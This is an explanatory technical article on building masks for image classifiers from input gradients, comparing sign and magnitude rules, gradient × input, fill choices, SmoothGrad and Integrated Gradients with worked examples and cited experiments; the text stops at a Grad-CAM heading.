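# Masking Image Pixels by the Sign and Size of Their Gradients

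## Image classifiers, gradients and masks

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "labrador" or "teapot". A gradient mask is meant to mark the pixels that one of those scores depends on. The classifier's gradient is a list of numbers giving how fast an output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and the mask uses these numbers to determine which pixels to keep and which to remove. The simplest rule keeps every pixel whose gradient is positive.

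People usually want a map of pixel importance so they can check the grounds of a prediction. Sankaran's course notes, *Saliency Maps* (2026), describe deep networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used to distinguish COVID-19 cases from healthy patients in chest radiographs. A map of pixel importance highlighted a hospital's tag in the top right corner of the image. The tag correlated with the diagnosis because the hospitals had supplied different mixes of patients, and measuring accuracy on images from those same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

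### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is an array of numbers with three dimensions: height, width and colour channel (red, green and blue). In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0, for no light, to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) describes AlexNet, a network that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each image has 50,176 pixel locations with three numbers at each, so a method that assigns one importance value to each location has to combine the three.

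Most networks shift or rescale pixel values before using them. AlexNet's preprocessing subtracts the average of the training images from each pixel, so a zero in the network's input represents average colour rather than black.

Mathematically, the classifier is a function from those 150,528 numbers to one number per class, 1,000 of them in AlexNet's case. The number for class c is its class score, or logit, written S_c. Scores can be any real numbers and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

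P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Gradient methods can differentiate either a class's score or its probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the score, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. In the example above, lowering the second and third scores by one each raises the first class's probability from 0.67 to 0.84, although its own score is unchanged. They gave this reason when describing a related technique, which generates an artificial image that a network rates highly for a chosen class, and they found that optimising the probability instead made the images less distinct. Practice still varies, and Sankaran's notes differentiate the probability. In what follows, f(x) means the score of one chosen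 class for the image x, unless the text mentions probabilities.

### The input gradient and how to compute it

Suppose we raise one of the 150,528 numbers by a tiny amount ε. The resulting change in f, divided by ε, approaches the partial derivative of f with respect to that number as ε shrinks towards zero. The input gradient, ∇f(x), consists of all these partial derivatives and has the same shape as the image. If one entry of the gradient is 0.02, a small increase in the corresponding number in the image raises the class score by about 0.02 times the increase.

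The input gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, while the network's weights stay fixed. It differs from the gradient used in training, which is the gradient of a measure of error with respect to the weights and is used to change them.

Nudging the numbers one at a time would take 150,528 runs of the network, plus one on the untouched image. Backpropagation gets the whole gradient from one run forward and one run backward. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, illustrates the method on a function of two inputs small enough to follow by hand:

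y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5

The forward pass computes and stores ln 2 = 0.693, the product 10, sin 5 = −0.959, and the result y = 11.652. The backward pass starts at the output with 1, the derivative of y with respect to itself, and works towards the inputs, multiplying by the local derivative at each step. The logarithm contributes 1/2 to x₁. The product contributes 5 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The sine term contributes −cos 5, about −0.284, to x₂. Adding the contributions at each input gives derivatives of 5.5 for x₁ and 1.716 for x₂, both from the same backward pass. A deep network has millions of such steps, but the procedure is the same.

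Image networks commonly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, s) for an input s. In the backward pass, it leaves the gradient unchanged where s was positive and sets it to zero where s was negative.

This is practical because backpropagation (or "reverse mode", the general name for the technique) takes relatively little computation. According to the survey, computing the full gradient of a function with a single output takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a later review, traces this observation to Phil Wolfe and calls it by its usual name, the cheap gradient principle. In the survey's timing test on a function of 50 variables, backpropagation took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the function, while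 nudging the variables numerically took 28.63 times as long. Backpropagation does need extra memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass, which the computer must either store or recompute.

### The original saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues displayed the input gradient as an image. They began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the entries of the input gradient. So they used those entries in place of the weights.

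For a colour image, each location (i, j) has three gradient entries, one per channel. Their saliency map keeps the largest in absolute value:

M_ij = max over channels k of |∂f/∂x_ijk|

A location with entries 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 therefore gets a saliency of 0.5. The map is an image-sized array of non-negative numbers, which are largest where a small change to the pixel would most raise or lower the class score. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, which a mask of positive gradients uses. Simonyan and colleagues expected the high values to fall on the object. To produce the map, they needed only a network trained on image labels and a single backward pass, without any object outlines.

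In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) pointed out that a linear classifier's gradient is the same list of weights for every image. A photograph of a robin and one of a blank wall would therefore have identical maps, which hardly explain what mattered in either picture. Fong and Vedaldi argued that nonlinearity reduces this problem in a neural network but doesn't remove it. They offered this as one explanation of why gradient maps look diffuse, with strong responses in places where a person sees nothing relevant. I mostly agree with their argument about the linear case, and it suggests that a pixel's importance has to depend partly on its own value.

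### Covering parts of the image

A more direct way to find out whether part of an image matters is to cover it and see how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and the technique is called occlusion. Fleuret's lecture handout *Visualizing the processing in the input* shows a typical version. A 32 × 32 square filled with the mean pixel value moves across the image two pixels at a time, and the network scores the altered image at each position. Hiding a labrador's head sharply lowered the labrador score. In a photograph of a penguin, the ice mattered a lot and the penguin did not.

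The drawback is the number of runs. On a 224 × 224 image, a square of that size moving in steps of two pixels has 97 × 97 = 9,409 positions, and each needs its own forward pass. Removing single pixels takes even more runs, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) cites times of up to hours for one image. The same paper notes that the result depends strongly on the number of pixels removed together.

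Occlusion works on any classifier that returns a score, even if its internals are hidden, while backpropagation needs a differentiable network. A gradient measures how the score responds to a slight change in a pixel, while occlusion measures how it responds to losing the pixel. In their lecture *Propagation-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) warn that sensitivity to small changes is "not necessarily related to feature removal".

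### Masks and the limits of the linear approximation

A mask is an array m of numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 means keep the pixel and 0 means remove it. Since an image array cannot have holes, something has to stand in for whatever the mask removes. With r for these fill values, the masked image is

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a number in the image is 200 and its fill value is 124. A mask value of 1 leaves 200, a mask value of 0 gives 124, and a mask value of 0.5 gives 162, halfway between. The mask may hold one value per location, shared by the three colours, or a separate value for each of the 150,528 numbers.

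Fong and Vedaldi used this formula with two fills, an average colour and random noise. They also deleted regions by blurring them, with the mask controlling the strength of the blur at each pixel. They treated the choice among these methods as part of the explanation's meaning, since an instruction to delete a region must specify what replaces it.

The gradient yields a prediction of what a mask will do to the score. For any altered image x′, the first-order approximation is

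f(x′) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (x′ − x)

in which the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Substituting the masked image for x′ gives the predicted change in score as a sum over all entries i:

Σ_i (1 − m_i) (r_i − x_i) ∂f/∂x_i

Entries that the mask keeps contribute nothing to the predicted change in score. Each removed entry contributes its gradient multiplied by the change from its old value to its fill value. Removing a pixel with a large gradient therefore has little predicted effect if its value is already close to the fill. When the fill is zero, removing entry i lowers the predicted score by x_i times its gradient, which is called gradient × input. Fong and Vedaldi derived the same product by differentiating the score with respect to the mask.

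This prediction is exact for a linear classifier. For any other classifier, it holds only when x′ is close to x. The error can grow quickly as x′ moves away from x, as the two-input function from the survey shows. When x₂ rises from 5 to 5.1, the gradient predicts an increase of 0.172 in the result, and the true increase is 0.167. When x₂ is set to zero, the equivalent of removing a pixel, the predicted decrease is 8.58 and the true decrease is 10.96.

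Masking an image is a large change, since it can move thousands of pixels at once across most of the brightness range. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes what a first-order account of such a change omits. The effect of removing one input is a first-order term plus higher-order terms in that input, such as one proportional to the square of the change. Removing a whole patch adds terms for interactions among its pixels. For instance, an eye might add little to a dog score once the other eye is gone, and no sum of separate single-pixel effects can capture that. The sign or size of a gradient is therefore a guess about the effect of a mask, which can be checked by running the classifier on the masked image.

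### Two uses of the word "attention"

Writers sometimes call these maps attention maps. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (2016) defines attention, in one of its methods, as the gradient with respect to the input, because if small changes at a pixel can greatly affect the output, the network is in some sense attending to that pixel. Attention in this sense is an array laid over the image, computed after the network has produced its output.

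The word "attention" has a separate technical meaning in transformers, a type of network first used for language. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer can classify images well when it receives them as a sequence of patches. Its attention layers combine information across the patches, as *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) describes, and this is part of how it computes the class scores. Altering the attention weights therefore alters the prediction, whereas computing a gradient mask doesn't unless someone feeds the masked image back in. A transformer has an input gradient like any other differentiable network, so one can build a gradient mask for it without examining its attention weights.

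### What a mask selects, and whether to trust it

Any mask built from a gradient raises two questions: what it selects, and whether the selection can be trusted. The first is about which property of a pixel makes the rule select it, and how that property relates to the pixel's contribution to the score. This is largely a matter of mathematics, and the formulas above already contain part of the answer. The second has to be answered with experiments. Sankaran requires a saliency map to reflect the trained model and not simply the structure of the picture, but a map can look sensible without meeting this requirement. In a textbook chapter also titled *Saliency Maps*, Molnar identifies the underlying difficulty: there is no ground truth for explanations, meaning no list of the pixels that a network really used.

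## What a positive or negative gradient says about a pixel

A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the class score, and a negative gradient means that darkening it slightly would. Neither shows whether the pixel's current brightness helps the class, which is what a person looking at a mask usually wants to know.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds $1.05 to the total if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if the person invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. The gradient is therefore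 a poor guide to what produced the total, although it is the right guide for deciding what to change. Some adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to mislead a classifier, also choose pixels by gradient sign.

Masking pixel i replaces its value x_i with a fill value r_i. To first order, masking that pixel alone changes the class score by about g_i (r_i − x_i), where g_i is the pixel's gradient. The pixel supports the class, relative to that fill, if masking it lowers the score. Under this approximation, that happens when the gradient is positive and the fill is darker than the pixel, or when the gradient is negative and the fill is lighter, so the gradient's sign alone can't determine whether the pixel supports the class.

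### A four-pixel example

Consider a linear classifier with four grey pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 3x₄, at x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0)

The score is 1.8 − 0.8 + 0.05 − 0 = 1.05. The removal formula is exact because the classifier is linear. The last three columns give the change in score from removing each pixel on its own.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Black fill (0) | Grey fill (0.5) | White fill (1) |
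|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | −1.80 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −1 | +0.80 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1.50 | −3.00 |

A mask that keeps pixels with positive gradients keeps pixels 1 and 3. With black fill, the masked image scores 1.85, well above the original. It scores −0.15 with grey fill and −2.15 with white fill, although only the fill has changed.

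Pixel 4 causes most of the damage. It is black, and brightening it would lower the score steeply, so its darkness supports the class, like the dark hole in the middle of a handwritten zero. The sign rule discards it because its gradient is negative. Filling discarded pixels with black hides this mistake because pixel 4 is already black.

Pixel 3 has the opposite problem, because the rule keeps it even though the pixel adds only 0.05 to the score. A positive gradient on a dark pixel means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, so the pixel may show where something is missing.

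The best mask depends on the fill. With grey fill, keeping pixels 1 and 4 gives 1.55. With white fill, the best choice is pixels 2 and 4, the two with negative gradients, which give 1.70. Black fill can only darken a pixel, so a linear classifier's score is highest when the mask keeps the pixels with positive gradients. With white fill, which can only lighten, it is highest when the mask keeps those with negative gradients. For any fill in between, the best choice also depends on whether each pixel is lighter or darker than its replacement.

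### Gradient × input

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) found that gradient × input gave much better saliency maps than the gradient alone. For the four pixels, gradient × input is 1.8, −0.8, 0.05 and 0. These values add up to the score of 1.05 because this classifier is linear and has no constant term. Pixel 4 ranks first by the size of its gradient but last by the size of its gradient × input.

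When pixel values run from 0 to 1, multiplying the gradient by the pixel value can't reverse its sign. A mask that keeps positive products therefore selects the same pixels as one that keeps positive gradients, except for black pixels, whose product is zero. This means that multiplying changes the ranking of pixels much more than the selection. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is zero, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. They also warned that the product can look sharper simply because the photograph is sharp, since a black and white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

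The remedy is to multiply the gradient by the difference between the pixel and the fill value instead. *BayesGrad* (2018), which explains predictions about molecules, uses (x_i − b_i) g_i, where b_i is a baseline the user chooses. A grey baseline of 0.5 gives 0.8, −0.3, −0.2 and 1.5 for the four pixels. Keeping the positive values selects pixels 1 and 4, which is the best mask for a grey fill.

We can change the baseline unintentionally through preprocessing. Suppose the preprocessing subtracts an average of 0.5 from each pixel value, so the four inputs become 0.4, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. If we add a suitable constant to the classifier, its score and its gradient of (2, −1, 0.5, −3) stay the same. But gradient × input is now 0.8, −0.3, −0.2 and 1.5. The value for pixel 3 has changed sign, and the value for pixel 4 has gone from zero to the largest of the four.

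Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) using MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black. They built two networks with identical weights, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for values from −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in the first layer so that both made the same predictions. The gradient maps were identical, but the gradient × input maps differed because the product is zero wherever the pixel value is zero. Those pixels are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes in the second.

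With mean-subtracted inputs, the product measures how far a pixel departs from the average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) supports this reading for normalised data but notes that the average may not be a state that can occur. *Attribution Mask* (2021) uses a related rule on normalised photographs, multiplying the gradient by only the sign of the input. A pixel then receives a positive value if it is brighter than average and has a positive gradient, or if it is darker than average and has a negative gradient. This in effect corrects the sign rule for a fill of average colour, and in the four-pixel example it again selects pixels 1 and 4.

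### Loss, score and probability

The sign also depends on which output one differentiates. Training code normally computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of error, which for an image of class c is usually L = −log p_c. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give its derivative with respect to a pixel:

∂L = −∂p_c / p_c

Every entry of the loss gradient has the opposite sign to the matching entry of the probability gradient. Someone who takes the loss gradient from training code and keeps its positive entries selects the pixels where brightening would lower the class probability. A magnitude mask would not reveal the mistake, because dividing every entry by −p_c leaves the ranking by size unchanged.

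The probability and the score can also disagree. Differentiating the softmax function gives

∂p_c = p_c (∂s_c − Σ_k p_k ∂s_k)

The sum is an average of the class scores' gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Brightening a pixel raises the probability of class c only if it raises that class's score faster than this average. The three classes in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If brightening a pixel raises their scores at rates of 1, 3 and 0, the first class's score gradient is +1, so a mask based on the sign of that gradient keeps the pixel. But the weighted average is about 1.4, so the first class's probability falls at a rate of about 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.27, and a mask based on the sign of the probability's gradient drops the pixel.

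If a pixel affects every class score equally, its probability gradient is zero, however large its score gradients are. Lerma and Lucas describe this special case and recommend using probabilities in general because of it. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) discusses how adding the same function of the image to every class score can change the score gradients without changing any probability.

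The choice of output depends on the question, because the score gradient concerns evidence for one class on its own, while the probability gradient concerns evidence for that class against its rivals. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) compared them by changing pixels very slightly in the directions of the gradient signs. Across nine networks, following the score gradient raised the score. Following a contrast between classes, equivalent to the probability gradient, raised the probability and the accuracy.

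They also masked photographs of birds, using maps from a late layer of the network rather than pixel gradients. One of these was Grad-CAM, a coarse map made by weighting a layer's feature maps by their averaged gradients. In images where the top two classes were both plausible, the top class started with 0.712 of the two classes' combined probability. Blurring everything outside the positive regions of its score-based map raised this share to 0.747, while doing the same with its probability-based map raised it to 0.858. The gap between the two maps was wider for the runner-up, whose share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the score-based map and to 0.759 with the probability-based one.

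*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives Grad-CAM's probability-based map as a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's map and the maps of the other classes, so it subtracts regions that support another class.

Replacing the blur with black or an average colour changed those Grad-CAM results by less than 0.02, very different from the four-pixel example. This is probably because a late layer's values measure how strongly a feature is present, with zero meaning absent, so a positive gradient on a feature that is present indicates support. For pixels, zero usually means black or average colour, so a positive gradient isn't enough to infer support.

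### Three colours at one location

The three colour gradients at one location can differ in sign. In the earlier example they were 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. A rule that keeps a location if any gradient is positive would keep this one. A rule that uses the sign of the gradient with the largest absolute value would drop it, as would a rule that uses the sign of their sum, −0.2.

The sum has the clearest meaning because it gives the rate of change when all three colours brighten by the same amount. Shrikumar and colleagues also summed over the colours, but they used gradient × input, which estimates the effect of removing the whole pixel.

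Using a separate mask value for each colour avoids having to combine the three gradients, but it changes the colours of the picture. If a pixel has red, green and blue values of 200, 180 and 160, and the mask sets only the green to zero, the pixel changes from pale beige to strong magenta. The classifier may respond to the new colour.

### Gradients that reverse on the way to the fill

Everything so far assumes that the gradient stays the same while a pixel moves to its fill value, but in a real network it may change. Suppose a pixel's effect on the score is x(1 − x), which is greatest at mid-grey. At x = 0.8 the gradient is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so a linear estimate predicts that turning the pixel black will raise the score by 0.48. The score actually falls by 0.16, so the pixel supports the class relative to black even though its gradient is negative.

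One response, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. In the example, the average gradient from black to 0.8 is +0.2, and 0.2 × 0.8 gives the true contribution of 0.16.

However, the average gradient depends on how much of the path it covers. Over the half of the path nearest the image it is −0.2, and over the nearest three quarters it is zero. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove more generally that the sign of the averaged gradient can change with the extent of the averaging, so it need not match the sign of the pixel's contribution. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally justified treating the two signs as the same.

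*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the reversals in one variant of its method, which attaches the gradient's sign at each step along the path. The contributions of a pixel whose influence keeps changing direction then cancel out, and the pixels with a consistent direction remain.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that on simpler models, gradient-based methods could correctly identify evidence against a class, and removing that evidence raised the class's output. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all of the methods predicted the sign of a contribution poorly. Reversals may partly explain this result.

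### Separate maps for positive and negative gradients

The most direct study of the sign rule is by Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*. They argued that the usual saliency map, which takes absolute values, confuses regions that should be brighter with regions that should be darker. They split it into two maps, where k runs over the colour channels and c is the predicted class:

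Positive: M_ij = max over k of ReLU(∂s_c/∂x_ijk)

Negative: M_ij = max over k of ReLU(−∂s_c/∂x_ijk)

A location with the entries 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 has a value of 0.2 in the positive map and 0.5 in the negative map, so it appears in both. This overlap is probably very common. If the three signs were independent coin tosses, seven in eight locations would have at least one positive entry. In the experiments, each map ran out of pixels to delete after about 80% of the image, which implies that at least 60% of locations were in both.

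Two further maps compare the predicted class with the others:

Active: M_ij = max over k of (∂s_c/∂x_ijk if it is the largest among all classes, otherwise 0)

Inactive: M_ij = max over k of (∂s_c/∂x_ijk if it is the smallest among all classes, otherwise 0)

The active map's test is stricter than requiring a positive probability gradient. If brightening a pixel raises one class's score faster than every other class's, it also raises that score faster than the weighted average of the others, so the class's probability rises too. The inactive formula, as printed, takes the maximum across colours of entries that are usually negative or zero, so a location becomes zero whenever one colour fails the test. Taking the entries' absolute values before the maximum would fit the description better.

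Llorente and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. Each has ten classes. They trained a basic convolutional network and a ResNet-18, a standard deeper design, on each dataset. The basic network reached test accuracies of 63% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Imagenette, and the ResNet-18 reached 76% and 84%. For Imagenette they also used pretrained versions of ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt, which reached 97% and 99%.

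They then deleted pixels in order of importance, mostly in steps of 10% of the image, and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means predictions changed after fewer pixels were deleted.

| Network and dataset | Absolute, black fill | Positive, black fill | Active, black fill | Absolute, white fill | Negative, white fill | Inactive, white fill |
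|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Basic network, Imagenette | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

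The signed maps beat the absolute map in every row. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the area under the black deletion curve fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The comparison with other classes added little, since the active map never beat the positive one and the inactive map beat the negative one only once. Llorente and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that pure black and white might be too extreme as replacements. They took the results as support for their hypothesis that signed maps better identify the pixels that matter to the network.

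### Why black deletion favours positive gradients

That conclusion seems too strong, because the test favours the signed maps by construction. Turning pixels black changes the score, to first order, by −Σ g_i x_i over the deleted pixels, where x_i is measured from black and so is never negative. In this approximation, deleting a pixel with a positive gradient lowers the score and deleting one with a negative gradient raises it, unless the pixel was already black. An absolute map mixes the two kinds of pixel, so their effects partly cancel.

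In the four-pixel example, the absolute map ranks pixel 4 first and the positive map ranks pixel 1 first. With black fill, deleting pixel 4 leaves the score at 1.05, while deleting pixel 1 lowers it to −0.75. With white fill, deleting pixel 4 lowers the score to −1.95, while deleting pixel 1 raises it to 1.25. Changing the fill reverses which map's first deletion lowers the score more, but it doesn't make either ranking a better account of the classifier.

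Llorente and colleagues expected this dependence on the fill and presented it as an advantage, since it makes the effect of each replacement easy to interpret. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but their results suggest that its sign often still correctly predicts the direction of the effect when pixels go all the way to black or white, which wasn't guaranteed for deep networks.

But the results don't show that positive gradients mark the pixels a network relies on. Negative gradients did about as well when the fill was white, with the same areas of 0.14 for the basic network on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 for ConvNeXt. A harder comparison would have ranked pixels by gradient × (input − fill), which also accounts for the fill.

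### Signed and absolute maps on photographs

Whether to keep the gradient's sign seems to depend on the images. Smilkov and colleagues observed that positive gradients are informative on MNIST, while absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. MNIST digits are always white, so a brighter pixel in the right place is evidence for the digit. In photographs, an object may be lighter or darker than its surroundings. Smilkov and colleagues gave the example of a ball, which would have a positive gradient when white on a dark background and a negative one when dark on a bright background.

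A toy score shows why. Let b be the brightness of the ball and a that of the background, and let the score be (b − a)², which depends only on contrast. The gradient is 2(b − a) with respect to b and −2(b − a) with respect to a. A white ball (b = 0.9, a = 0.1) therefore has a gradient of +1.6 and its background −1.6, while a dark ball (b = 0.1, a = 0.9) has −1.6 and its background +1.6. The score is 0.64 in both cases, but a mask that keeps only positive gradients keeps the white ball in one picture and the background instead of the dark ball in the other. The absolute value is the same for both balls and both backgrounds, which is reasonable because contrast depends on the ball and the background equally.

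Researchers disagree about what negative gradients mean, and Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, sort their views into three groups. Some treat negative gradients as noise or as evidence for other classes, some think their meaning depends on the data, and some think they also mark important features. Huang and Liu investigated the question by modifying five gradient-based methods and comparing each modified version with the original on general photographs, skin lesions and scenes.

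Keeping only positive gradients improved the deletion score by 4% to 11%, while keeping only negative ones worsened it by 2% to 11%. In the reverse test, which restores the most important pixels first, absolute values did best, with gains of 11%, 1% and 12% on the three datasets. Positive gradients gained 5%, 0% and 10%. The losses from negative gradients were modest, which is hard to explain if they are merely noise.

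A test that retrains networks on masked images gives some support for keeping the gradient's sign. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) ranked pixels by the gradient multiplied by the sign of the input. For an ordinary ResNet-18, this ranking did better than ranking by absolute gradient when less than half of the image was masked. It did no better than a random ranking for simple fully connected networks trained on pictures of clothing.

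Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, ran a test that avoids the bias of black and white fill. They trained networks to switch to a particular class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels had caused the prediction. They then replaced the pixels that a map ranked highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. This fill can be lighter or darker than what it replaces, so neither sign has a built-in advantage. Absolute values did better than signed ones for all three gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet.

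## Building a mask from a gradient map

To turn a gradient into a mask, one has to pick an output to differentiate, decide whether to keep the sign, combine the three colour channels, decide whether to average several gradients, set a threshold, enlarge the map if it is smaller than the image, and choose what replaces the masked pixels. Another approach, which takes more computation, adjusts the mask itself over many gradient steps.

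### Choosing the output and combining the colours

The gradient can be taken of any output that the network computes differentiably. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, differentiated the class score before the softmax and noted that a word in an image caption could be used instead. The output can also be a comparison between classes. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review Finer-CAM, a method that explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. It would suit a network that has to tell two breeds of dog apart.

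The colour rule also limits the thresholds available later, because a map of largest absolute values can't become a sign mask.

### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

An image's gradient can change sharply when the image barely changes. Smilkov and colleagues followed the three colour gradients of one pixel while altering a photograph by too little for a person to notice. The gradients fluctuated strongly, although the network went on classifying the photograph correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, and averages the results over n noisy copies:

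SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_j ∇f(x + ε_j), with each ε_j drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues got the best balance between sharpness and structure when σ was 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, or roughly 25 to 50 brightness levels in an 8-bit picture. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. Fifty copies take fifty forward and backward passes, still far fewer than occlusion needs. They judged the maps by eye, so these settings are guidelines for clear pictures and may not be the best for masks.

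Averaging can change both the sign of a pixel's gradient and the pixel's rank. Suppose the gradient in four noisy copies is 3, −2, 2 and −2. The average is 0.25, so a sign mask keeps the pixel, but a fifth copy could reverse that decision. A magnitude mask based on the same average ranks the pixel low. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 2.25 instead, which ranks the pixel above one whose gradient is 1 in every copy. Averaging the signed values first therefore favours pixels whose gradients have a consistent sign across copies.

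### Integrated Gradients: averaging along a path

SmoothGrad samples images close to the original. Integrated Gradients, which the previous section used on a single pixel, averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline image b to the image x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

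In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the exact result. Users can check the approximation by adding up the values for all the pixels, because the exact values sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

Averaging gradients along a path from a baseline helps when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a mask based on it would discard the input. The gradient along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2 is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

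Completeness doesn't guarantee that the highest-ranked pixels can produce the score by themselves. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. But a mask that keeps x₁ and resets x₂ to 0 produces an output of min(1, 0) = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function to show that another method, Shapley–Shubik, gives each variable half the credit, and they considered the choice between the two methods' answers somewhat subjective.

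The sign rule can also give odd results on these maps. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of lesions in the retina had positive values and the interiors had negative ones. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the edges. A mask that keeps only positive values would therefore keep the edges of the lesions and remove their interiors.

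Integrated Gradients is often recommended on mathematical grounds. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since published counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms, one of which combines completeness, linearity, zero credit for unused inputs and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. These results concern how to divide a score among inputs, and thresholding a good division does not necessarily produce a good mask.

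The baseline serves the same purpose as the fill value, so it makes sense to use the same image for both. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image for object recognition because it contains no object and gives a score near zero. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) used a grey baseline and reported many false positives among very light and very dark pixels, where the factor x_i − b_i is largest.

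### Grad-CAM: weighting a late layer's features

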